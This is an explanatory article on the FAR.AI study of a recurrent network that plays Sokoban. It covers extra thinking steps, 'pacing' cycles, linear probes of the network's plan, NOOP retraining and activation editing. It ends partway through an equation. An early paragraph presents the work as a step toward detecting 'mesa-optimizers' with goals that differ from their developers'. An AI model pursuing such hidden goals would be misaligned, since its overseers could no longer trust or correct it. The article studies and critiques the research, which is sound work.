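# Thinking time and pacing in a Sokoban-playing recurrent network: the FAR.AI study by Taufeeque et al.

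## The game, the network and the study

Sokoban is a Japanese puzzle video game, first sold in 1982, in which the player pushes boxes around a warehouse until each one stands on a target square. A careless push can make a level unsolvable, so the game is a popular test of whether a program can plan. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a small neural network by trial and error to play the game, then asked whether it had learned to plan without a built-in planning procedure. Most of the team worked at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation in Berkeley, California. The network's design, DRC(3,3), comes from DeepMind, where Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) noticed in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* that it solved more levels when they made it wait before its first move.

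FAR.AI is interested in a puzzle game because it worries about "mesa-optimizers", networks that pursue goals through internal reasoning and whose goals may differ from the ones their developers trained for. In *Pacing Outside the Box*, a post on FAR.AI's website, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) call the study a first step towards detecting such networks automatically. The Sokoban player is harmless, and small enough that researchers have some hope of fully understanding how it works.

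### Sokoban and its levels

The player moves one square at a time, up, down, left or right. Walking into a box pushes it one square, unless a wall or another box is in the way. The player cannot pull boxes.

Most of the difficulty follows from that last rule. To push a box left, the player has to stand on its right, so a box in a corner can never move again because walls occupy the squares the player would need to push from. A box against a straight wall can move along the wall but never away from it, which makes the puzzle unsolvable if no free target lies on that line. *Solving Sokoban with Forward-backward Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives the corner push as its example of an irreversible move, and notes that solutions run much longer than in chess or Go. Other traps depend on the order in which boxes are placed, since a box on one target may block the only corridor to another, and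 the player may not find out until many moves later.

Weber, Racanière and colleagues (2017) reasoned that if people have to think ahead in such a game, an artificial player should also benefit from simulating its moves internally. Their agent, described in *Imagination-Augmented Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used a learned model of the game to look five moves ahead. It solved 85% of levels, compared with less than 60% for an ordinary network without the model.

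The same paper describes the level generator behind Boxoban, DeepMind's public set of Sokoban levels. Each level is a 10×10 grid with four boxes and four targets. The outermost squares are always wall, so the player has an 8×8 area to work in. In *boxoban levels*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2018) list 900,000 "unfiltered" levels for training, 100,000 for validation and 1,000 for testing, all taken directly from the generator. They also list 450,000 medium levels for training and 50,000 for validation, and 3,332 hard levels, which FAR.AI's paper rounds to about 3,400.

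The harder sets consist of levels that earlier networks failed. For the medium set, Guez and colleagues trained a smaller DRC with a single layer and reset its memory before every move. It solved about 95% of the unfiltered levels. They then generated new levels and kept those that this network could not solve in ten attempts. For the hard set, they trained a full DRC(3,3) on a mixture of unfiltered and medium levels until it solved around 85%, and kept the first 3,332 levels of a separate medium batch that it failed ten times. The medium levels were therefore selected for being too hard for a small network without memory, which matters when interpreting better results from a network with memory.

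### One move of DRC(3,3)

DRC stands for Deep Repeating ConvLSTM. In DRC(3, 3), the first 3 is the number of recurrent layers, and the second is the number of times the network runs through all of them before each move. Each run through the layers is called a tick.

A move begins with a tiny picture of the board, 10×10 pixels, in which the colour of each pixel gives the contents of one square. An encoder of two convolutional layers turns the picture into a grid of the same size with 32 numbers, or channels, on each square. (A convolution applies one small set of weights at every position, so a square's new values depend on the square and its neighbours.)

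The encoded picture then enters the three recurrent layers. Each is a ConvLSTM, a convolutional version of a standard memory unit, and each keeps two grids of 32 channels: a store $c$ and an output $h$. At tick $n$, layer $d$ updates them by

$$c_d^n = f \odot c_d^{n-1} + g \odot u, \qquad h_d^n = o \odot \tanh(c_d^n)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the grids number by number. Here $u$ is candidate new content. The gate $f$ sets how much of the old store survives, $g$ how much of the new content goes in, and $o$ how much of the store the layer passes on. The layer computes all four with 3×3 convolutions over the same inputs: the encoded picture, the output of the layer below, its own output from the previous tick, a channel that marks the edge of the board, and a summary of the whole board. The bottom layer has no layer below it, so it takes the top layer's output from the previous tick instead.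 This closes the loop, and whatever the top layer worked out in one tick is raw material for the bottom layer in the next.

A step that DeepMind named pool-and-inject summarizes the board. For each channel, the network takes the mean and the maximum over all the squares, combines the two with learned weights and copies the result back onto every square. Without pooling, information travels slowly, because a 3×3 convolution reaches only one square in each direction. Nine layer updates (three layers, three ticks) carry a signal about nine squares, roughly the width of the board. Pooling makes information about one corner available everywhere at the next tick, but doesn't preserve its location. When Guez and colleagues removed pooling, the network learned more slowly at first but ended up just as good.

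After the third tick, the network flattens the top layer's output into 3,200 numbers and feeds them to an ordinary layer of 256 units. That layer feeds two output layers: the policy, which gives a probability for each of the four moves, and the value, a single number that estimates the reward still to come. Based on the layer sizes in FAR.AI's paper, these final layers hold about 820,000 of the network's 1.29 million parameters, while the three recurrent layers hold only about 446,000. The 256-unit layer takes a fixed number of inputs, so the network can't handle boards larger than 10×10.

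Write $s_t$ for all the stores and outputs after move $t$, $x_t$ for the encoded picture and $F$ for one tick. The whole move is then

$$s_t = F(F(F(s_{t-1}, x_t), x_t), x_t)$$

and the important term is $s_{t-1}$. The network starts each move from the state in which it finished the previous one, so a computation that does not fit into three ticks can continue during the next three. This hidden state is also what gives a thinking step its point. In a thinking step the network receives the same picture again and updates its state, but the game ignores the move it picks.

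For comparison, Taufeeque and colleagues trained a ResNet, a deep convolutional network without recurrence. It has nine blocks and 3.07 million parameters, more than twice as many as DRC(3,3). It computes each move in a single pass from the picture of the board and carries no information over to the next pass. It always computes the same probabilities for the same board, so waiting cannot improve its choice of move.

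### Training and scores

The team trained both networks with IMPALA, a reinforcement learning algorithm in which many copies of a network play in parallel while a learner adjusts the weights. Between updates, 256 copies played 20 moves each. Training covered 2.003 billion moves on the unfiltered training levels, slightly more than the planned two billion because of a rounding error. The method is model-free, meaning it has no model that predicts the board after a move and no routine that compares lines of play. The network maps pictures to moves, and training makes a move more likely when it leads to more reward than the value output predicted.

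The network gets a reward of 1 for pushing a box onto a target and 10 for finishing the level. It loses 1 for pushing a box off a target and 0.1 for each step. Future rewards are discounted by a factor of 0.97 per step, so the finishing bonus counts for about 4 rather than 10 when it is thirty moves away, which is the median solution length in the unfiltered training set. Training therefore encourages the network both to finish the level and to place whichever box is quickest to place now, and these aims can conflict.

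Guez and colleagues print the penalty for each step as 0.01, while stating that they follow the reward scheme of Weber and colleagues. FAR.AI gives it as 0.1, and the 0.01 is probably a misprint. A solved level earns 14 before step penalties, and DRC(3,3) averages 10.52 on unfiltered test levels, which fits a penalty of 0.1 and games of about 35 moves. InstaDeep, an AI company, also uses 0.1 in its own Boxoban environment. FAR.AI's team asked two of the 2019 paper's authors about the setup and learned that some of the paper's parameter counts were typographical errors, but this correction did not extend to the step penalty. The difference matters for any argument about wasted moves, because ten of them cancel the reward for a box if the penalty is 0.1, compared with a hundred if it is 0.01.

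At the end of training the two networks solved these shares of levels:

| Levels | DRC(3,3) | ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, test | 99.3% | 97.9% |
| Medium, validation | 76.6% | 59.4% |
| Hard | 42.8% | 26.2% |

Both networks solve nearly all unfiltered levels, although the ResNet fails three times as often. The gap widens on the filtered levels. The ResNet is the larger network, so size cannot explain the gap. The two designs differ in more than memory, so the comparison does not isolate memory's effect. The scores also come from one training run of each design, which the team picked from five. Networks of this family can solve more than 42.8% of hard levels. Guez and colleagues reached 80% with a nine-layer DRC trained on medium levels, which FAR.AI did not use to train its networks.

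### Planning as behaviour

Many textbook definitions of planning require an explicit model of the world and a procedure that looks ahead in it, so a model-free network cannot qualify. Guez and colleagues thought this too strict. They questioned whether a definition should exclude a network that had learned to imitate a planner almost perfectly because of how it works inside. They proposed a "behaviourist approach" and named three things that a planner ought to do.

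A planner should generalise to unfamiliar situations. DRC(3,3) solved 99% of unseen unfiltered levels, and raising the number of boxes from four to seven reduced its success by only 3.5%, compared with 34% for the agent of Weber and colleagues. A planner should also learn from little data. When trained on 10,000 levels instead of 900,000, DRC(3,3) did 6.5% worse on new levels than on its training levels, whereas the one-layer DRC(1,1) did 33.5% worse. Finally, a planner should make good use of extra time to think, as DRC(3,3) did.

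Thinking time is a more informative test than generalisation. A network with good rules of thumb can also generalise, and the ResNet solved 97.9% of unseen levels without carrying any computation over from move to move. The ResNet cannot use extra thinking time, and a simpler recurrent network that DeepMind tested, without the grid-shaped memory, gained nothing from it. However, a benefit from thinking time shows only that a network is still working something out, without identifying what that is.

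Taufeeque and colleagues therefore treat plans and search as separate questions. They define a plan as a sequence of actions that the agent intends to take, and search as a way of choosing a plan by considering many, evaluating each by its predicted outcome and picking the best. A network could have a plan without having compared it with any others.

### Three versions of the paper

The study has appeared in three versions that make different claims. The first, *Planning Behavior in a Recurrent Neural Network That Plays Sokoban*, is a July 2024 paper for a workshop on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out how a network computes by examining its insides. In it, Garriga-Alonso, Taufeeque and Gleave (2024) study only the network's behaviour. They track how the effect of thinking steps changes during training, and they describe redundant moves at the start of levels, which they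 interpret as the network "pacing" to gain time.

The second version, from October 2024, has Taufeeque as first author and a longer author list. In it, the team uses linear probes to study the network's activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results to predict whether some fact holds. The box-direction probe predicts, for each square, whether a box will next leave that square up, down, left or right, or not at all. The team scores the probes by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of positive predictions that are correct) and recall (the share of true cases the probe finds), so a probe cannot score well just by predicting positive every time.

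This October text also makes the strongest claim about search. Its introduction says the evidence "highly suggests that the RNN [recurrent neural network] implements an online search algorithm", but acknowledges that heuristics spread over several steps could produce the same behaviour.

By the third version, in May 2025, the team had retrained the network with NOOPs (actions that do nothing in the game). It was also more cautious, with only "low confidence" in its finding on the absence of search. Anyone who cites FAR.AI for the claim that a Sokoban network searches is probably citing the October version.

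## What extra thinking steps do

All three versions of the study build on one experiment, which treats the network as a black box. The team gives DRC(3,3) $n$ thinking steps at the start of a level, with $n$ between 0 and 16, then lets it play normally. Each thinking step adds three ticks, or nine layer updates, so six steps add 54 updates to the nine that usually come before the first move.

Without thinking steps, the network solves 76.6% of the medium validation levels. Taufeeque and colleagues found that six steps raise this to 81.3%, and that the score falls slightly by sixteen. The second billion steps of training raised the score on the same levels from 70.4% to 76.6%, so six thinking steps give about three quarters of the gain from doubling the training, without changing the weights. One guess about the decline is that the network had no do-nothing action in training and rarely saw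 the same picture many times in a row, so a long wait may put its hidden state in a range unfamiliar from training.

With 50,000 levels, chance can account for a few tenths of a percentage point at most. A bigger worry is that the result comes from one trained network. Guez and colleagues had already tested five networks on the same 5,000 medium levels, with up to ten forced steps, and saw a gain of about five percentage points. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the test on another DRC(3,3), trained for an eighth as long and given a symbolic description of the board instead of a picture. It also solved more levels with up to five thinking steps, on samples of 1,000 medium and 1,000 hard levels. Adrià Garriga-Alonso of FAR.AI is an author of both studies, so this check is not fully independent.

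### Levels won and lost

The net gain hides larger movements in both directions. With six thinking steps, the medium levels divide as follows:

| Result compared with no thinking steps | Share of levels |
|---|---|
| Newly solved | 6.87% |
| No longer solved | 2.23% |
| Solved both times, higher return | 18.98% |
| Solved both times, same return | 50.16% |
| Solved both times, lower return | 5.26% |
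| Unsolved both times | 16.50% |

With extra thinking steps, the network solves 29% of the levels it otherwise fails, and fails 3% of those it otherwise solves. The extra steps change the network's state, and on a borderline level any change might turn a failure into a success or the reverse. Some of the newly solved levels are probably due to this kind of luck, so the net change in levels solved is the better measure of how much thinking helps.

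The return is the total reward for a level, so among solved levels a higher return means fewer moves. Half of the levels earn the same return with and without thinking, so the return evidently excludes the six forced thinking steps, which would otherwise lower it by 0.6. A network that waits for six steps and then saves three moves counts as faster by this measure, although it took longer overall.

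The team describes three medium levels, labelling the boxes A to D and the targets a to d so that the optimal solution places the boxes in alphabetical order. In one level, without thinking steps, the network first pushes box C one square to the right. It then tries to push A to its target, but this cuts B off from b, and the network can no longer solve the level. After six thinking steps, it places A first, which leaves room for B and C.

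The network solves the second level with or without extra thinking steps. Without them, it walks back and forth several times before it starts pushing boxes, which the team interprets as pacing to gain time. When given the extra steps first, it goes straight to box A.

In the third level, extra thinking steps lead to a worse solution. Without them, the network places the boxes in the optimal order: it pushes C partway, places A and B, then finishes C and D on the way back down. After thinking, it places B first and has to double back for A before it can place C and D. It still solves the level, but more slowly.

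### Less greedy play

Taufeeque and colleagues attribute much of the gain to less greedy play. A greedy player pushes a box onto a target as soon as it can, even if that makes the other boxes harder or impossible to place. The discounted rewards encourage greedy play.

Their evidence is when the network places each box. On levels that it solves with six thinking steps but fails with none, the network places the first three boxes later and the fourth sooner when it has the thinking steps. Without them, it places the first box about four steps earlier than it does with them.

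This comparison has a selection problem. The sample includes only levels where the unaided run failed, and a hasty push is one way to fail, so the sample will overrepresent hasty unaided runs. A second run that succeeded for any reason, including luck, would tend to look more patient. The fourth box's timing is even weaker evidence, because the unaided run never had all four boxes in place on these levels. The team also plots the timings over all levels, which avoids selecting for failure. In the October version, however, the average for each box covers only the levels where the network placed that box, so the mix of levels can change with the number of thinking steps.

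The team considers another objection, that waiting might help only by keeping the network from making a disastrous push in its first few moves. They answer that without extra thinking time, the network takes more than six steps on average to place its first box, so in many levels the extra time must lead to a better solution rather than just prevent an early mistake. That is plausible, though the average could also exceed six if the network placed the first box quickly in many levels and very slowly in some.

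Handmade levels avoid the selection problem. Bush and colleagues made 200 of them by rotating and reflecting 25 designs, each built around a corridor with one entrance. One target is on the entrance square with a box beside it, and another box and target are at the far end. Pushing the near box onto its target earns an immediate reward but seals the corridor, so the player has to push that box out of the way first. Their agent solved none of these levels without thinking steps and the vast majority with them.

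In a similar set of levels, the agent needed more thinking steps when the corridor was longer. To solve at least half of the levels, it needed no thinking steps when the corridor was 2 squares long, two when it was 10 and three when it was 14. One would expect this if the agent has to work back from the far box before it can register that the entrance must stay open.

The layout of these levels guaranteed that a greedy push would fail, so nobody had to pick out failures afterwards. Because the levels are artificial, they don't show how much of the 4.7-point gain on medium levels comes from reducing greed. They do show that an agent of this design can be greedy by default and stop being greedy when it has more time. Bush and colleagues give their step penalty as 0.01, a tenth of FAR.AI's, so a large step penalty is probably not the only cause of the greed.

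### Which levels benefit

Taufeeque and colleagues grouped levels by the number of thinking steps the network needed to solve them. Levels that needed more steps had longer optimal solutions on average.

The team computed the optimal solutions with A\*, a standard search algorithm. A\* keeps a list of positions it could explore next and always picks the one with the lowest sum of moves made so far and estimated moves remaining. The team estimated the remaining moves by adding up each box's distance to its nearest target, counted in horizontal and vertical squares. Each level took from a few seconds to 15 minutes to solve.

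The number of positions A\* expands before it finds a solution is another measure of difficulty, but it is a poor guide to which levels need thinking steps. In October 2024 the team wrote that the two do not correlate. A caption in the later version mentions a "weak correlation toward the end", and the team takes its weakness as a sign that A\* and the network use different heuristics. Many promising side branches can make a puzzle hard for A\*, but apparently they add little to the time the network needs. The length of the route matters more. That would fit a network that builds its plan a piece at a time, and *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), a later analysis of the same released network, describes the mechanism that extends plans from tick to tick.

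### The effect over the course of training

At successive checkpoints in training, the team subtracted the network's score with no thinking steps from its score with eight. Most of the benefit appeared within the first 70 million steps of training, less than 4% of the full run. In the later version of the paper, Taufeeque and colleagues report that the benefit grew a little more until 200 million steps, then held steady on hard levels and slowly shrank on medium ones. In October, they had described the benefit on hard levels as still increasing.

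Taufeeque et al. speculate that the network learned better heuristics for when to think on medium levels, and so became less short-sighted without extra thinking steps. A simpler explanation is that the benefit on medium levels may have shrunk because the network had fewer failures left to fix, without any change in how it uses its time. Without extra thinking steps, it failed 52.1% of medium levels after 100 million steps of training, but only 23.4% by the end. It still failed more than half of the hard levels at that point.

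Bush and colleagues also saw the benefit emerge early. They tested their agent after every million training steps for the first 50 million, giving it five thinking steps on 1,000 medium levels. The benefit correlated strongly with how well linear probes could read the future movements of the agent and the boxes from its activations. Many things improve at once in early training, so this correlation alone is weak evidence that the readable plan causes the benefit.

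### What happens to the plan

Taufeeque and colleagues used the box-direction probe to track the plan during the extra thinking steps. They measured the plan's size by counting the squares where the probe predicts a push, and by adding up the lengths of the unbroken chains of pushes that start at a box. Both measures grow with more thinking steps, and the probe's F1 score also rises. The plan also improves from one tick to the next within a single step.

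The F1 score compares the predicted pushes with the ones the network later makes, not with the optimal solution, so a bad plan that the network carried out would score as well as a good one. The rising score therefore shows that the network is settling on what it will do. The higher solve rate is the evidence that its plans also get better. Improvement during thinking steps is more informative than improvement during ordinary play, when the probe's task may get easier simply because fewer pushes remain. During a thinking step, the board does not change and the whole level is still to be solved.

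Bush and colleagues found the same pattern in their agent. They made it wait five steps at the start of 1,000 levels, and they read its plan after each tick. The predictions of box and agent movements became more accurate over the 15 ticks in all three layers.

### Smaller and shallower networks

Taufeeque and colleagues found that thinking steps help the one-layer DRC(1,1) much as they help DRC(3,3). Its plan also grows longer and more accurate, but it remains a weaker player. The box-direction probe reaches an F1 score of 72.3% on DRC(1,1) (60% according to one caption), compared with 84% on DRC(3,3), and does worse on pushes far in the future. A thinking step also involves much less computation in DRC(1,1), where six steps make only six layer updates, fewer than DRC(3,3) makes before an ordinary move.

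More thinking does not help DRC(1,1) solve longer levels. The levels it solves with extra steps have about the same average optimal length however many steps it gets, which the team takes as a sign of limited planning capacity. In a caption in their post for FAR.AI's website, Taufeeque and colleagues attribute this finding to DRC(3,3), which contradicts their own text. The caption most likely belongs to the graph for the smaller network.

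Networks that make the same number of layer updates per move can benefit differently from thinking steps. Bush and colleagues trained a DRC(9,1), which runs nine layers once per move, and a DRC(1,9), which runs one layer nine times. With five thinking steps, the first solved an additional 5.3% of medium levels and the second only 0.8%. DRC(1,9) has no more weights than FAR.AI's DRC(1,1), which did gain from thinking steps after twenty times as much training. DRC(1,9) may therefore have gained little because it trained too briefly, rather than because it repeats a small set of weights.

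A shallow network can also make up for its lack of depth while it plays. In *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*, Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026) trained recurrent Sokoban agents that run their layers only once per move. They compared a two-layer agent with a four-layer agent. Both used about the same computation per move, because the two-layer agent did more work in parallel within each layer. At the start of a level, probes found more complete plans in the four-layer agent, but the two-layer agent caught up over the next few moves. These were ordinary moves rather than thinking steps, so the two-layer agent had to start acting on a less complete plan, yet it performed almost as well as the four-layer agent.

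## Pacing in circles to gain thinking time

Even when it isn't forced to wait, the network sometimes takes extra time at the start of a level by walking a few squares and returning to where it began before heading for a box. Taufeeque and colleagues call this pacing. The walk leaves the board unchanged and each step carries a penalty of 0.1, so one would expect training to have removed the behavior.

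Taufeeque et al. hypothesize that training reinforces pacing because it gives the network more time to compute. A pacing step updates the hidden state just as much as a thinking step does. The player moves, but the walls, boxes and targets stay put, so any plan for the boxes that the network forms while pacing still applies when the player returns.

One guess is that training produces this pacing through ordinary trial and error, which doesn't require the network to have any notion of time. An untrained network moves almost at random and often walks in circles by accident. If it solves hard levels slightly more often after circling, the learning algorithm makes circling more likely on similar levels.

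### When pacing pays

A simplified example shows how much pacing has to achieve. Ignore the rewards for individual boxes, and suppose that the network can either solve a level in 30 steps or pace for six steps and solve it in 36. If it fails, the level runs to the 120-step limit either way. With a discount of 0.97 per step, the return for finishing at step $T$ is

$$R(T) = 10 \cdot 0.97^{T-1} - 0.1\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} 0.97^{t}$$

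This gives 2.14 for 30 steps and 1.22 for 36. Failure costs 3.25 in step penalties. Let $p$ be the chance of solving the level without pacing and $q$ the chance with it. Pacing pays if

$$1.22q - 3.25(1-q) > 2.14p - 3.25(1-p)$$

which simplifies to $q > 1.20p$. The six steps have to multiply the chance of success by about 1.2.

On a hard level that the network has a 40% chance of solving, six steps of pacing must raise that chance to 48%, a factor of 1.2, to be worthwhile. On a level that the network already solves more than 83% of the time, six steps can never be worthwhile, because even certain success would be too small an improvement. The required factor barely depends on the length of the level. Each step of delay shrinks the difference between success and failure by about 3%, so $k$ steps of pacing need a factor of roughly $0.97^{-k}$. Walking away and coming back takes at least two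 steps, which need a factor of only 1.06.

The example leaves out two effects of pacing. Pacing delays the rewards for individual boxes, which increases the loss. But it may also lead to a shorter solution, and if it saves as many steps as it uses, there is no net loss.

Six forced thinking steps multiply the solve rate on medium levels by only 1.06. By the arithmetic above, that would justify only about two steps of pacing. The comparison is rough because the forced steps are added to the pacing the network already does on some of these levels. Still, a network that paced for six steps on every medium level would probably lose reward. If training does favour pacing, it should do so selectively, on levels the network would otherwise be likely to fail.

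### When the cycles happen

To measure pacing, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for cycles, runs of moves that return the game to an earlier state. After merging overlapping cycles, they found 13,702 on the medium validation levels. If they played all 50,000 levels in that set, this is about one cycle for every four levels. The count may include more than pacing, since a player can also complete a cycle by pushing a box one way, walking round it and pushing it back.

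Most cycles start in the first five steps. Extra computation should help most then, when all four boxes still need a route and one wrong push can make the level unsolvable. When the team made the network think for six steps before its first move, about 75% of these early cycles disappeared.

The one-layer DRC(1,1) also circles mostly at the start of levels, and more than 60% of its cycles disappear with extra thinking steps. So the behavior isn't specific to one set of weights, although the same team trained both networks in the same way.

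### Replacing a cycle with thinking steps

The team also tested individual cycles. Whenever the network was about to start a cycle of $N$ steps, they gave it $N$ thinking steps instead, then compared its next moves with those it had made after the original cycle. In at least 60% of levels, the moves were identical for at least 30 steps, which is as long as a typical solution to an unfiltered level. So in most levels, standing still had much the same effect as pacing.

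The 60% figure is hard to judge without a baseline. Many Sokoban levels have few sensible solutions, so the network might have played the same moves after any short wait. Giving it fewer than $N$ thinking steps would be a useful control. If one thinking step worked as well as six in place of a six-step cycle, the cycle's length would have little to do with how much computation the network needed.

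A second measure was whether the network started circling again. In the $N$ steps after a natural cycle, 98.8% of runs had no new cycle, compared with 82.4% after $N$ thinking steps. The effect of the thinking steps is large, because without them the network would have begun a cycle in every case. But the network still circled more often after thinking steps than after a natural cycle.

Part of that difference may come from how the team counted cycles. They merged overlapping cycles, so a cycle that led straight into another was counted as one longer cycle. This method makes it rare to find a new cycle right after a natural one. The test also covers little time when $N$ is small. After replacing a two-step cycle, for example, the team checked only the next two steps.

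Taufeeque and colleagues overstate this result in FAR.AI's blog post. They write that 82.39% of cycles "disappeared" when the network had time to think, and that this confirms that "the network uses these cycles to formulate a plan". They measured the share of cases with no cycle during the next $N$ steps, so some of the missing cycles may only have started later. They also leave out the 98.8% figure, which shows that thinking steps were not a complete substitute.

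### Pacing or indecision

These results are also consistent with the network starting to move before it has settled on a plan, then changing course. In October 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues described a level they had built with one box next to a target and two equally good routes for the player. The network takes three steps along the right-hand route, then returns to the start and goes left. When the team edited the network's activations on the first step to favour one route, it followed that route without the detour.

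That detour is a cycle, but it looks more like indecision than a need for more time. Thinking steps would probably remove it too, because the network could settle on a route before moving. The 75% drop in early cycles and the substitution experiment therefore don't distinguish pacing from indecision.

The two explanations are closely related. The original network had no do-nothing action, so it had to move even when its plan was incomplete. Walking back and forth is much safer than pushing a box in the wrong direction. Training may have taught the network only to avoid pushing boxes too early, and the circles may be a by-product. In that case, the extra computation would still be useful, but it would not be why the network walks in circles rather than, say, towards the nearest box.

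### Training with a do-nothing action

For the 2025 version of the paper, Taufeeque and colleagues tested the incentive more directly. They retrained the network with a do-nothing action (NOOP) at penalties from 0.05 to 0.1, while keeping the penalty for an ordinary step at 0.1. They trained three seeds (runs with different random starting weights) for 800 million steps. The networks used NOOPs in place of steps in cycles, and the combined number of NOOPs and cycle steps stayed roughly constant.

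This is the best evidence that training favours waiting. In the earlier experiments the researchers imposed the thinking steps, but here the networks learned to wait even though every NOOP reduced their reward. If the cycles were just clumsy walking, there would be little reason to expect NOOPs to replace them, and even less to expect the combined total to stay level.

NOOPs could also replace circling in levels that the network can no longer solve, where thinking has no benefit. Once a box is stuck in a corner away from any target, the player can only wait for the level to end, and a NOOP with a penalty of 0.05 loses the least reward. The replacement is therefore better evidence for the hypothesis when it happens early in levels that the network goes on to solve, or when a NOOP has the same penalty as a step.

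The solve rate also fell from 70% to 60%. The team calls these rates similar, but the 10-point drop is twice the gain that the original network gets from six thinking steps. Results from three seeds may vary a good deal, since the team describes its training runs as much less stable than DeepMind's. Even so, the experiment shows that the networks learn to wait when they can, but it doesn't show that having an easy way to wait makes them better players.

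### The plan during a cycle

If pacing gives the network time for useful computation, its plan should be poor when a cycle starts and improve during the cycle. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this by using the box-direction probe to compare steps in cycles with steps at similar points in levels where the network was not circling.

The probe's F1 score was 51% at the start of a cycle, compared with 68% at the matched steps. The network therefore tends to circle when its upcoming pushes are harder to read from its activations, as one would expect if it has not yet settled on a plan. This is consistent with the selective pacing implied by the reward calculation, but indecision would produce the same pattern.

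The score then rose by 0.96 percentage points per step during cycles and by 0.60 points per step elsewhere. (A caption in the same paper gives 1.40 and 0.84, nearly the same ratio.) *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* cites the faster rise as a sign that the network moves in cycles to gain extra computation when it needs it.

The lower starting point may be enough to explain the faster rise during cycles. Starting at 51% leaves 49 points to gain, compared with 32 when starting at 68%, and in both cases the network closes about 2% of the remaining gap per step. A perfect score isn't a realistic ceiling, since the probe reaches only about 84% overall. If the ceiling is set at 84%, the plan closes its gap more slowly during cycles than elsewhere. A fairer comparison would match the steps by F1 score as well as by time.

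The probe is another source of doubt. The team trained it on hard levels and left out the first five steps of each because the plan was still forming. Most cycles start in those steps. The matched steps come from the same part of the level, so this should lower both scores, though not necessarily by the same amount. The levels where the network circles may also be harder to predict for reasons unrelated to pacing.

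The scores support the claim that the plan keeps developing while the network walks. The hypothesis requires this development, but doesn't require it to be unusually fast.

### Undertraining and lost levels

Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the cycles are not just flaws that more training would remove. They note that the ResNet plays worse but almost never circles, and conclude that two billion training steps are enough to remove cycles that do serious harm, and probably enough to remove those that do moderate harm.

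The second half of that argument is weaker. Because the ResNet has no memory, it is liable to repeat a cycle until time runs out, which can lose it the whole level. DRC(3,3) finishes a cycle with a different hidden state and can carry on, so in the 30-step example above, a two-step cycle reduces its discounted return by only about 0.3. The ResNet therefore had a much stronger training incentive to stop cycling. The comparison shows that this amount of training can remove cycles that can lose a level, but it is little evidence that training can remove cycles that reduce return only slightly. The networks that learned to use NOOPs are better evidence against undertraining.

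Lost levels account for some of the remaining cycles. After a push that makes a level unsolvable, the network may have a hundred steps left, during which more thinking cannot help and it will inevitably revisit old positions. But lost levels cannot easily explain why cycles are concentrated in the first five steps, since the network has lost few levels by then.

The network can also get stuck in a loop in a level that is still solvable. Taufeeque and colleagues show a level in which it pushes a box onto a target, removes it to make room for another box, and keeps swapping the two. More time doesn't resolve the conflict. A count of repeated game states can include this behavior, although it isn't pacing, because the boxes move.

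### What "deliberate" can mean

In the October version, Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that the network "deliberately goes in cycles to get more time to think". They trained a linear probe to test whether the network represents being in a cycle. This probe could use activations from the whole board, while the box-direction probe uses those from one square at a time.

The probe did poorly, with an F1 score of 31%. A probe that always predicted a cycle would score 12.8%, which implies that about 7% of the steps in the test were part of a cycle. The team concluded that the network does not represent whether it is in a cycle.

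The failure of a linear probe does not rule out a nonlinear representation. This probe's training data also left out the first five steps of each level, so it included few of the cycles that matter most. The correct answer is also hard to predict on the first step of a walk, because it depends on whether the network will later turn back, which the network may not yet have determined.

Still, these experiments don't show that the network represents a need for more time and circles because of it. The circling can be called "deliberate" only in the weaker sense that training has shaped the network to circle in situations where the delay tends to improve its play. The NOOP experiment supports this reading, which doesn't require the network to monitor itself.

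In the October version, the team also counts pacing as evidence that the network searches among possible plans. But waiting could also help a network that follows a simpler rule, if the rule takes several steps to compute, for instance because signals need time to cross the board. The team argues against signal delay on what they call weak evidence. Pooling already spreads information quickly, and the ResNet plays worse although each of its passes covers a larger area. Pacing alone doesn't show whether the network is searching or doing some other computation that is unfinished when the first move is due.

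## The plan inside the network and later work on the released model

The network's behaviour does not show what it is computing while it waits or walks in circles, so Taufeeque and colleagues trained linear probes to predict its future moves from its activations. They then edited the activations to see whether the moves changed.

### Reading the plan square by square

Bush and colleagues developed this probe design for their own DRC(3,3) agent. They reasoned that what happens on a Sokoban square depends mainly on the squares around it, and that the agent's hidden state has the same layout as the board. An agent that plans might therefore store its plan in pieces, each at the square it concerns.

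The box-direction probe is applied to one square at a time. Its input is the 64 activations at that square from each layer, usually from all three layers, which gives 192 numbers. The agent-direction probe takes the same input and predicts which way the player will next leave the square. Bush and colleagues' version instead predicts the side from which the player will next step onto the square. To label the data, the team let the network finish each level, then recorded what had happened next on every square. Each step supplies 100 training examples, one per square, and the probe applies the same weights to all of them.

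On 1,000 medium levels, the box-direction probe reached an F1 score of 86.4% and the agent-direction probe 72.3%. The agent's moves are probably harder to predict because it often has several equally short routes. The readable plan extends about 50 moves ahead, beyond the 30 moves of a typical solution to an unfiltered level.

Some of these moves might be easy to guess from the board alone. To check this, Bush and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on the agent's input instead of its activations, and this probe did far worse. Using a 3×3 patch instead of one square improved the input probe a lot but the activation probe very little. Evidently, the agent had already gathered the relevant information at each square.

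A network without recurrence can also contain a readable plan. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a box-direction probe on the ResNet and got an F1 score of 84.5%, although this probe used 1,024 activations per square. Probes on single layers of the ResNet scored at most 63.9%, so different layers probably compute different parts of the plan. The ResNet has no memory, so its plan does not improve over the course of a level the way DRC(3,3)'s does.

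### Changing the plan

A probe can predict a move from activations that play no part in choosing it. To test whether the activations affected the network's choice, Taufeeque and colleagues edited them so that the probe predicted a different move, then checked whether the network made that move.

Let $h$ be the activations that the probe reads and $p$ its weights for the desired direction. Leaving out a constant, the probe's output for that direction is $h \cdot p$. The team wanted the smallest change to $h$ that would raise this output to a chosen level $\alpha$, which is

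$$h' = h + \frac{\max(0,\ \alpha - h \cdot p)}{\lVert p \rVert^2}\, p$$

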